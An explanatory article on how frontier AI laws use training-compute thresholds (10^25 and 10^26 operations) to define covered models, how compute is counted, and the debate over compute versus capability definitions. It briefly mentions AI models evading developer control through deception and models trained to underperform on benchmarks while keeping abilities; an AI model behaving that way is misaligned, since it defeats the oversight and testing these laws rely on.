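# Compute and Scale Thresholds in the Legal Definition of Frontier AI Models

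## What the laws cover and how training compute is counted

Frontier AI laws place duties on companies that develop the most capable, or most heavily trained, general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. These models can write software, explain chemistry and carry out long tasks on a computer. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have such laws, and several bills are before the US Congress. Lawmakers have nearly always used the amount of computation that went into training a model to decide whether a law covers it.

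These laws target rare and very large harms. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became the template for the other two states' laws, focuses on "catastrophic risk". Its text, reproduced in the online AI policy archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

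Governments largely agree on what developers must do about such risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes. All nine call for developers to write and publish a safety framework, and to assess and reduce their models' risks. They differ on which developers, models and harms they cover. EU law, for instance, also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

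Frontier AI laws need their own definition of scope because the ordinary legal meaning of "AI" is very broad. In California's SB 53, an "artificial intelligence model" is, roughly, any engineered system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment. This includes spam filters and programs that read X-rays. The legislature narrowed the scope with two requirements. The model must be a "foundation model", meaning that its developer trained it on a broad data set, designed it for general output, and made it adaptable to a wide range of tasks. This excludes spam filters. The model must also have taken more than 10^26 operations to train, which excludes almost all the remaining systems.

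### Training compute and how to estimate it

"Compute" can mean the chips or the work the chips do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the work to the distance a car travels; a chip's performance, in operations per second, is then the car's speed. Training compute, the distance in this comparison, is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or addition of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The abbreviation often causes confusion because engineers also write FLOPS for operations *per second*. The thresholds in these laws are all totals, so a slow cluster of chips running for a year and a fast one running for a month can reach the same figure.

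To train a language model, a developer feeds it text in small pieces and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts the next piece better. The internal numbers are its parameters. The pieces are tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. From these two quantities anyone can make the standard estimate of training compute:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. The 6 is approximately the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes 2 operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working back through the network to calculate how the parameter should change takes about 4 more.

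Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published both quantities: 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens.

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations, and the American one is 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B's training compute was nearly four times the EU threshold and a little more than a third of the American one. Meta would have had to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to cross the American threshold.

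One can also calculate the total from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the operations per second each chip can perform, the share of that speed the chips actually achieve, and the length of the run. Suppose a developer has 16,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and runs them at 40% of that speed. Together they perform 6.4 × 10^18 operations per second, so they would reach 3.8 × 10^25 operations in about 69 days and 10^26 in about six months.

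The formula is an approximation that suits some models better than others. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a fraction of the parameters process any given token. For these models, N should be the number of active parameters, which can be far smaller than the advertised total. The formula also describes pre-training, the main training run, in which the model learns from a very large body of text. Developers do more work on a model after pre-training, and whether that work counts is a legal question.

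### The thresholds side by side

The figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order required reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models" and told the Secretary of Commerce to define in technical terms which models had to be reported. Until the Secretary did so, two interim thresholds applied. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, from the research group Epoch AI, quotes them: 10^26 operations for models in general, and 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses or the order of the amino acids in a protein. The order gave no calculation for either figure. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, Michelle Lopes Maldonado notes that no model on the market had crossed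 10^26 at the time, and finds no strong technical basis for that threshold or for the definitions that followed.

President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, but its compute threshold was already in use elsewhere. American legislators have continued to use it since. The threshold was a stopgap for one reporting duty, and it is now the common definition of a frontier model in US law.

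| Instrument | Training compute | Further conditions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26 operations; more than 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data | Interim figures, pending a definition from the Secretary of Commerce | No longer in force; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 (2024) | More than 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose models only; the figure creates a presumption | In force; Article 51 has applied since August 2025 |
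| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Foundation models only; extra duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | In effect since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | As in California | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | More than 10^26 operations | As in California | Governor Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026; safety-framework and audit duties begin on January 1, 2028 |
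| Great American AI Act (US House, June 2026) | More than 10^26 operations | Foundation models only; developer's annual revenue above $50 million, with extra duties above $500 million | Discussion draft; the FRONTIER Act grew out of it |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (US House, July 2026) | More than 10^26 operations | Foundation models only; extra duties in two tiers, by revenue and AI spending over 36 months: above $50 million and at least $1 billion; above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | In committee; a rewrite is under way |
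| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 (US House, July 2026) | None | Training cost above $100 million at US cloud prices; at least $500 million earned from the system in the prior year | In committee |

The three state laws are nearly identical on this point, but New York's first version differed. As the legislature first passed it, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act combined the 10^26 figure with a requirement that the computing cost more than $100 million. The final version follows California's law on which models are covered, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The original also covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. According to Maldonado, the amendments removed that too. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 on the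 understanding that lawmakers would amend it, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026.

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "systemic risk", but the developer can contest that classification, and the European Commission can also apply it to models below the threshold. Under the American laws, a developer whose foundation model passes 10^26 FLOP cannot contest its classification in this way.

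Federal law still has no threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, adopted the states' figure but added a revenue floor for every developer it would cover. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that this departs from the state laws, where revenue matters only for the extra duties. The two representatives dropped the floor from their next bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its future wording is uncertain because Trahan released a summary of a new version on November 19, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was not yet out. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors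 must reintroduce it.

The federal proposals also include the only two measures without a FLOP figure. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the tests in one of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, which measures a training run in dollars. The other is a June 2026 executive order that lets developers volunteer their models for government testing before release. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, President Trump let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models the order covers.

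### What goes into the total

A compute threshold is only as definite as its counting rule. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and that published estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run, excluding test runs and everything developers do to the model after pre-training.

California's SB 53 uses a broader count, which includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, such as medical questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, each attempt is scored, and the model is adjusted to favor the kinds of attempts that scored well. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same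 rule, as does the FRONTIER Act with small changes of wording.

A model's compute total can therefore grow over its life. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and later adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and crosses the 10^26 threshold. An outside estimate based on 6 × N × D for the pre-training run would still give 9 × 10^25. A developer can also be covered before it has used enough compute to cross the threshold, because SB 53's definition of "frontier developer" includes someone who has started training a model and *intends* to use that much.

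It is unclear what makes a modification "material", because SB 53 does not define the word. The FRONTIER Act defines its equivalent term, "substantial modification", as a significant change in how a developer *deploys* a model, such as releasing its parameters to the public or adding a feature. Neither example need involve training, so the definition is little help for counting training operations. The bill would leave the detailed criteria to regulations.

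It is also unclear whether a company that modifies another's model becomes a frontier developer. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and publishes its parameters, and a small software firm then fine-tunes it for hospitals with another 10^21, about a hundred-thousandth as much. The counting rule includes "the original training run" without specifying whose, so the laboratory's compute might count toward the firm's total. In California the firm is probably not a frontier developer, because SB 53 elsewhere requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" the threshold quantity, and the firm has used far less. The version of the Illinois bill that the state senate passed lacks those words. It refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which leaves the firm's position more open. Under SB 1047, an earlier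 California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, fine-tuning with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have produced a new covered model, and anything less would have produced a "derivative" of the old one.

Developers increasingly use one model to generate training data for another. EU law counts this computation even though it is not training in the narrow sense. The EU total covers activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, with "synthetic data generation" among the examples. The American texts do not mention it. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a model and another 3 × 10^24 to generate data for it. The EU total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold. An American lawyer could defend either including or excluding the data generation. The choice would have no effect under American law at that size, but if both amounts were ten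 times larger, it would determine whether SB 53 applied.

It is similarly unclear which operations count in reinforcement learning. The model must generate attempts before it can learn from them, which takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token generated. SB 53 counts "computing for" reinforcement learning. The most natural reading includes both generating the attempts and learning from them, but a developer near the threshold would have a reason to read it more narrowly.

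The American laws count "integer or floating-point operations" regardless of precision, meaning how many digits each number has. Developers can train faster by using lower-precision numbers, but a low-precision multiplication counts as much as a high-precision one.

### Wording, principle and the two ways to miss

A legal rule's wording determines what it covers, and its principle is the general reason for covering those things. The wording can cover more or fewer cases than the principle supports. For example, many fairground rides turn away anyone shorter than 140 centimetres, on the principle that nobody should ride whom the harness cannot hold. Height is a *proxy* here, a measurable feature used in place of what the rule is really about. *Over-inclusion* occurs when a rule covers a case that its principle gives no reason to cover, as when the ride turns away a stocky adult of 138 centimetres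 whom the harness would hold. If the ride admits a very thin boy of 142 centimetres who could slip out from under the bar, that is *under-inclusion*, because the rule leaves out a case that its principle gives reason to cover. Raising the limit to 145 centimetres would keep the boy off, but it would also turn away more adults whom the harness would hold.

In principle, the 2023 executive order was concerned with models that might make it substantially easier for non-experts to build or use weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Its interim wording instead set a threshold of 10^26 operations, which does not directly measure any of these abilities.

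Whether a law covers too many models or too few depends on the principle behind it, and SB 53 has more than one. In the statute's opening findings, California's legislature expressed concern about capabilities that pose catastrophic risks. It also wanted the law to follow "the very most advanced" systems and to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP might turn out to be mediocre at biology, hacking and everything else on the list of dangers. Covering it would be over-inclusive if the principle is catastrophic risk, but correct if the principle is that the public should know what the heaviest investors in AI are building. The legislature also anticipated under-inclusion, acknowledging in the findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that California may then need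 further legislation.

Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act provide for the possibility that their definitions will stop serving their purpose. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definition of "frontier model" so that it still applies to models at the frontier. Changing the threshold would take a new statute. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let an Under Secretary of Commerce change the threshold directly. The official would have to aim for one that covers the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and no others. However, the Under Secretary could only raise the threshold, so a dangerous model below 10^26 would stay outside the law until Congress amended it.

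## The case for training compute as a first filter

The main defenders of compute thresholds argue that a law needs an easy way to separate the few models that deserve close scrutiny from the many that do not, and that training compute is the best one available. They do not claim that a model becomes dangerous at 10^26 operations. They call the threshold a filter because crossing it only leads to further tests, whose results should determine what the developer must do.

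Heim and Koessler (2024) make this argument most fully in *Training Compute Thresholds*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization in Oxford. Heim also co-wrote *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which reaches much the same conclusions, so the two works are not independent support for each other. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested 10^26 FLOP as a possible threshold in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a few months before the executive order used it. Some of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that a law based on such a threshold might cover.

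These works offer six reasons, and often run them together:

1. Models with more training compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to carry more risk.
2. Nobody can reliably predict what a model trained at a new scale will be able to do, so the largest runs deserve attention first.
3. A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will take before training it.
4. Compute is cheap to count, and outsiders can check the count.
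5. A developer who cuts compute to avoid the rule will usually end up with a less capable model.
6. High compute means high cost, so the rule spares small developers.

Only the link between compute and capability is a reason to think that a model is dangerous. The unpredictability of new scales is only a reason to examine a model, since one that nobody yet understands may turn out to be harmless. The other four are reasons to find compute a convenient measure, and a regulator could accept all four without knowing whether the models above the line were more dangerous than those below it.

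### From compute to risk

Heim and Koessler's central argument links training compute to potential harm. Training a model with more compute lowers its *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts material such as the next word of a text. A model with lower loss is usually better at practical tasks, and a model that is better at them can usually do more harm.

The link from compute to loss is the strongest. Researchers have found that loss falls along regular curves, known as scaling laws, as compute grows. The link from loss to ability is weaker, because loss averages over all the text a model predicts, while legislatures worry about a few particular skills. Anderljung and colleagues concede that loss is an unreliable guide to performance on any single task. Larger models did worse on some tasks, although further scaling reversed some of those results.

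Capability leads to risk in two ways. First, many skills can be used for both good and harm. A model that can find software flaws for the owner to fix can also find them for an attacker. Second, capable models attract more users and more important work, so their mistakes matter more. But Heim and Koessler admit that capable models also make fewer mistakes, and that nobody has the data to say which effect is larger. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with an attack.

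Each imperfect link further weakens the relationship between compute and risk. Suppose each link had a correlation of 0.8, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one, and compute affected risk only through this chain. In the simplest case, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. I invented these figures for illustration. Heim and Koessler give none of their own, but they accept the general point and call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

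A crude proxy can still be useful if the differences are large enough. Training compute varies between models by factors of thousands and millions, so a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is very likely to be more capable than one trained with 10^22. Compute is almost useless for comparing the capabilities of a model at 9 × 10^25 with one at 1.1 × 10^26, although the law treats them quite differently.

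### Unexpected abilities at new scales

Anderljung and colleagues put more weight on the difficulty of predicting what a model will be able to do. A model's loss improves smoothly with scale, but particular abilities can appear quite suddenly. Their examples include unscrambling words, answering questions in Farsi, and modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Developers could not have predicted the scale at which their models would acquire these skills, and the same might be true of the ability to design a pathogen.

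Other researchers have called these jumps a "mirage" produced by all-or-nothing scoring. On a test with five-digit answers, a model that gets each digit right half the time will get the whole answer right about 3% of the time. If its accuracy on each digit rises to 90%, it will get the whole answer right 59% of the time. Its score has risen nearly twentyfold, although the underlying skill has less than doubled.

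Anderljung and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing results are often what matters, since a self-driving car either crashes or does not. They add that a smooth measure helps forecasters only if they know in advance which one to use. An answer to a mathematics problem might be "less wrong" because it is numerically close or because only one step in the working is mistaken, and the two measures would give different forecasts. The reply is good enough for this purpose, because even if every jump is an artifact of scoring, a regulator still lacks a reliable forecast of when a model will first give working instructions for a weapon.

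Regulators should therefore look first at models trained with more compute than any before them. Heim and Koessler divided models into three tiers, using mid-2024 figures: above the frontier (10^26 to 10^27 operations), at the frontier (10^25 to 10^26), and below it (10^24 to 10^25). They consider models above the frontier the most important to cover because these may have abilities nobody has seen before. The executive order covered only that tier, while the EU also included models at the frontier.

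*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, makes a similar case. It appeared soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill he had criticized for looking at cost and computation instead of actual risk. The article addresses "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that models do not have yet but may soon acquire. It proposed setting the threshold between the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and the compute expected for GPT-5. Developers would test every model above the threshold for dangerous abilities, and if they found none, the government would raise the threshold.

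This argument supports a moving threshold better than a fixed one. When the first model passes 10^26 operations, nobody knows what it can do. After developers have tested 20 such models, they have a better idea of what a model that size can do, so this reason for covering the twenty-first is much weaker. Heim and Koessler mention a frontier-relative threshold, which moves automatically with the largest training run so far. It might be set at a tenth of that run's compute. Even this threshold would miss some novel models. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a better algorithm or better data can make a model novel without making it larger than its predecessors.

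### Knowing, counting and checking

Some legal duties make sense only if they begin before a model is finished. For example, a developer should protect a model's parameters during training because a thief could steal them before release. A test of the model's abilities comes too late to trigger that duty, but developers can estimate training compute in advance because they plan large runs in detail for financial reasons. The EU's AI Act relies on this planning, and one of its recitals notes that developers allocate compute in advance and can therefore tell whether they will cross the threshold.

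Counting training compute also takes little effort, while a serious test for dangerous abilities takes experts and time. Heim and Koessler would simplify the count further by including only pre-training. They point out that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, that other companies often do it, and that recounting after every round would be a burden. EU and California lawmakers chose to include later training anyway, and Heim and Koessler's argument has since weakened because it depended on later training continuing to use little compute.

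Outsiders can check a developer's compute count without seeing the model's design or training data. A cloud company, for example, already records how many chip-hours each customer uses, because it bills for them. If each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations per second, reaching a threshold of 10^26 operations takes at least 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 28 million chip-hours. A customer who has rented only 5 million chip-hours from the company cannot have reached the threshold on its chips alone.

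This check can miss a run that a developer spreads over several cloud companies or does in its own data center, where no outside company keeps a bill. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* discusses proposals to make developers and cloud companies report their usage, and to build chips that can verify claims about it. Transformer calls secret training very unlikely, since few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That seems right for a large company with much to lose in the United States or Europe, but less so for a developer who rents chips in a country without reporting rules.

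A developer might avoid the threshold honestly, by training a smaller model. Heim and Koessler argue that this does little harm, because with the same methods, less compute produces a less capable and therefore less risky model. They contrast this with a threshold based on scores on a *benchmark*, a standard test for comparing models. A developer could avoid that threshold by training its model to do badly on the test while keeping the ability the test is meant to measure.

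The argument works for large cuts in compute but not for small ones. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations could fall below the American threshold by using a quarter less data, and the model would probably be only slightly worse. The developer could also train several models below the threshold and combine their outputs. Heim and Koessler also say that improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers get the same ability from less compute, are ordinary progress and not evasion. That fairly describes developers' motives, but the law still doesn't cover a dangerous model trained below the threshold.

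### Cost and small developers

Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in chip rental, and one of 10^26 about $70 million. These figures exclude salaries and everything after pre-training. Anderljung and colleagues had earlier put the cost of 10^26 operations at close to $100 million or more. Few startups and no ordinary university laboratory could pay that, so a threshold at this level exempts them without requiring a definition of a "small" company.

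Anderljung and colleagues want this exemption to be clear, so that academics and small companies do not need lawyers to find out whether a law covers them. They add that these developers' models will probably contribute very little to overall risk. That claim needs support from the link between compute and capability, because a laboratory's low budget is not itself evidence that its models are safe.

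Transformer argues against critics of compute thresholds that if a law relied directly on dangerous abilities instead, someone would have to test every new model to find out whether the law covered it. Large companies could afford the tests, but many startups could not. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counted more than 200 models above 10^23 operations, at a time when none was known to have passed 10^26. The objection is strong against a law that requires full testing of every model, but weaker if the law uses some other cheap test first.

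The protection also weakens over time. According to Heim and Koessler, the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $35 million in 2026 and less than $20 million in 2028, so a fixed threshold would gradually reach smaller companies. American legislators were undecided in 2026 about whether compute alone gives enough protection. When the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act dropped their earlier revenue floor, they relied on the compute threshold to exempt small developers from the bill's basic duties.

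### From the filter to the duties

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the sequence that Heim and Koessler describe. If a laboratory plans to train a general-purpose model with 300 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, its training compute will be 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than five times the EU threshold.

The laboratory must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. At this stage the Commission knows that a large model is coming, but nobody knows whether it will be dangerous. The laboratory takes precautions anyway, such as guarding the parameters against theft while training continues.

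Once there is a model to test, the laboratory runs benchmarks and red-teaming exercises, in which experts try to get dangerous help out of the model. Heim and Koessler want the testers to fine-tune the model and make other improvements before testing it, because people will use the improved version and the raw one may look weaker than it is.

The laboratory's precautions should depend on what the experts find. If the model gives a novice real help with a pathogen, the laboratory needs strong safeguards and tight security before releasing it. If the experts find nothing of the kind, the laboratory should be free to relax its precautions. It can also argue under Article 52 that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end.

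The law only partly works this way. The Act requires every developer of a model with systemic risk to reduce those risks and provide adequate security, but it does not specify in detail how the measures should vary with the test results. Heim and Koessler argued that the codes of practice, which were to spell out the duties, could and should vary them in this way.

Under Heim and Koessler's general rule, a crude measure should trigger only duties that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, such as notification and testing, while burdensome and lasting duties need a measure that tracks risk more closely. For example, two developers could each train a model with the same 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP of compute, one after removing nearly all virology from the training data and the other after adding as much as possible. A law that chose safeguards by compute alone would require the same protection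 against biological misuse for both models.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose using compute to select models for scrutiny, and then relying mainly on capability thresholds, which state what a model must be able to do before it needs more safeguards. Ideally, regulators would limit the risk itself, as they do in some other industries. In American aviation, for instance, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Estimates of the risk from AI are still too unreliable for such a rule, so Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend using risk limits to help set the capability thresholds.

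Regulators in other fields commonly use numerical thresholds to decide what to examine more closely. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and investigates in depth only if it does. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks they create.

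If a compute threshold catches a harmless model, later testing can correct the mistake. The developer pays for an evaluation and, in a well-designed system, can then be released from further obligations. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, nobody has to evaluate it, so the mistake may not be discovered until the model has done harm. Calling the threshold "only a filter" therefore answers the complaint that it covers too much, but not the complaint that it covers too little.

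The defenders know this and suggest several remedies. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. Transformer points to versions of SB 1047 that also covered models with abilities similar to those above the line, which it admits is "a bit of a fudge". Anderljung and colleagues worry that a developer could publish a model just under the threshold and someone else could then train it further, past the threshold. They suggest minimal requirements for releasing open models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute.

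Another remedy is to set the threshold lower than seems necessary. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. With a tenfold gain, a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26. A regulator worried about abilities at 10^26 might therefore set the threshold at 10^25, although this would cover more harmless models and more small companies.

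Some dangers need a different kind of rule. Specialized biology models generally take about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose ones, and Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for them. They exclude copyright and privacy violations from the harms such thresholds should cover, because these do not depend on a model's size. They also exclude discrimination in areas such as hiring, which depends largely on how people use a model. Transformer adds sexual images made without the subject's consent to the list of exclusions.

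### Users, spending and demonstrated impact

Transformer considers three alternatives to training compute: a model's number of users, the money spent on it, and its demonstrated impact. The article rejects all three because they are less closely related to performance. It adds that many such measures become available only after release, when it may be too late to prevent harm.

Heim and Koessler compare a longer list. Their ratings, some of which appear below, are a first attempt based on judgment rather than measurement.

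| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Available before development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
| Effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |
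| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes |
| Harm | High | Low | Medium | No |

Training compute is useful as a first filter because it is easier to measure, harder to evade and available earlier than several measures that correlate better with risk. The case for it is therefore mostly about convenience, and it is strongest at the very start of the process, where convenience matters most.

The number of users measures one type of danger better than Transformer allows. If a model makes a harmful mistake once in a million conversations, the harm grows with the number of conversations. But user numbers are a poor measure of the danger from a model that someone steals before release, or one that a single terrorist uses once. These cases are closer to the disasters that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent. Heim and Koessler suggest adding user numbers to a compute threshold if the aim is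 also to catch the most widely used models.

A more basic problem with demonstrated impact, as with the last row of the table, is that the most convincing evidence that a model can cause a catastrophe comes only after it has caused one. A law can use past harm to decide on compensation or to withdraw a product, but for harm on this scale it also needs a measure that works beforehand.

Transformer's case against spending is the weakest of the three. The article gives no figures to show that spending predicts performance worse than compute does, and it elsewhere relies on the "close correlation between compute and costs" to argue that thresholds spare startups. Developers can also estimate the cost of a run in advance. A better objection is that a fixed dollar amount buys more compute over time. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and after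 one doubling in compute per dollar it would buy about 2.9 × 10^26. A dollar threshold would therefore exempt larger and larger models, which helps small developers but makes the law less likely to cover a dangerous model.

### Which way the threshold should move

The defenders agree that the threshold needs regular revision but disagree on whether to raise or lower it. One reason to lower it is that developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability as algorithms become more efficient. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that the threshold could fall by a formula linked to new models' benchmark results, much as governments adjust sums of money for inflation. Effective compute would also account for efficiency gains, because it measures how much compute a model's training would have needed with an earlier year's methods. Heim and Koessler find effective compute promising but advise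 regulators not to use it yet, because researchers have not agreed on which measure of performance to adjust by.

Legislatures also have reasons to raise the threshold. Testing may show that models of a certain size are harmless, or society may get better at defending itself. Cheaper chips and better methods may also put powerful models within reach of startups and universities, and a legislature may want to spare these developers from regulation. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that raising the threshold only because compute has become cheaper means accepting more risk.

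Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time therefore depends on its main purpose. It should fall as methods improve if the aim is to cover models above a certain level of ability. It should rise with the largest training runs if the aim is to examine whatever is new, and it should also rise if the aim is to spare small companies. The FRONTIER Act allows the threshold to be raised but never lowered, which suits the last two aims and works against the first. Transformer avoids this problem by limiting its argument to when a dangerous ability first appears, and leaves open how the law should treat smaller models that acquire the ability later.

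Defenders of compute thresholds also haven't worked out where the line should be. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists among its open questions how much training compute corresponds to the systems of concern, and what the law should do about risks from systems below the threshold. Transformer acknowledged in 2024 that OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, might mean that training compute was becoming less important, and suggested counting reinforcement learning or inference compute as well. Anderljung and colleagues made no definite recommendation and called none of the definitions they considered fully satisfying. Their approach also assumes that highly capable models will remain expensive to build. They write that if millions of people could build one, governments might have to put more effort into regulating how people use such models and defending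 against dangerous uses.

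## The case for defining frontier models by capability

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly want to use compute to choose which models to examine, and capability to decide what the developers must do. Other writers want the definition itself to be based on capability. They argue that if a legislature is worried about models that can help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, the law should cover all models with those capabilities, however much compute went into them.

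*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the legal research group Institute for Law and AI, explains that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Rules built on layered proxies tend to drift from their purpose, partly because companies start to manage whatever number the rule uses. Defining frontier models by capability removes the compute proxy, and the definition still works if developers learn to achieve the same capability with less compute.

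A legislature could also define frontier models directly by risk, instead of using capability as a proxy for it. It could then exempt a highly capable model that has proved harmless. But risk estimates are still unreliable, so the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, treats capability as a workable compromise. The Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that companies use capability thresholds more than any other kind in their own safety frameworks.

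Companies' use of capability thresholds in their own frameworks is weaker support for a legal definition than it appears. A company's staff use its framework to decide when to add safeguards, and the company can rewrite a threshold that turns out to be unclear. Under a statute, every developer needs to know in advance whether the law applies to it, because it can be fined for not complying.

### Near the best, or able to do harm

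A definition based on capability can be *relative*, meaning it depends on how a model compares with the best models of the day, or *absolute*, meaning it depends on whether the model can do some particular thing.

Article 3(64) of the EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" in relative terms, as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, defines "frontier" more broadly, to include general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

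The Frontier Model Forum's capability thresholds are absolute; its example is a system that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. President Biden's 2023 executive order also included an absolute definition, along with its better-known compute figures. The definition covered models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, and models that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

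A single word can determine whether a capability threshold is fixed or moving. Koessler and colleagues point out that an early British government definition compared models with "today's most advanced models", and that a later version dropped "today's". The change replaced a threshold fixed at the capabilities of 2023 with one that rises with every new leading model.

California's legislators tried to set a fixed capability bar. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute "in 2024". The second test was meant to catch future models that reached the same ability with less compute. The final version of the bill replaced it with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. The Institute for Law and AI notes that this reversed the effect. The performance test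 had extended the bill to models below the compute threshold, whereas the cost test could exclude models above it.

| Definition | A model qualifies if | Does the bar move? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(64) | Its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models | Yes, with the best models |
| Brundage and colleagues | Its performance is at most a year behind the best | Yes, a year later |
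| SB 1047, May 2024 version | It should perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024 | No |
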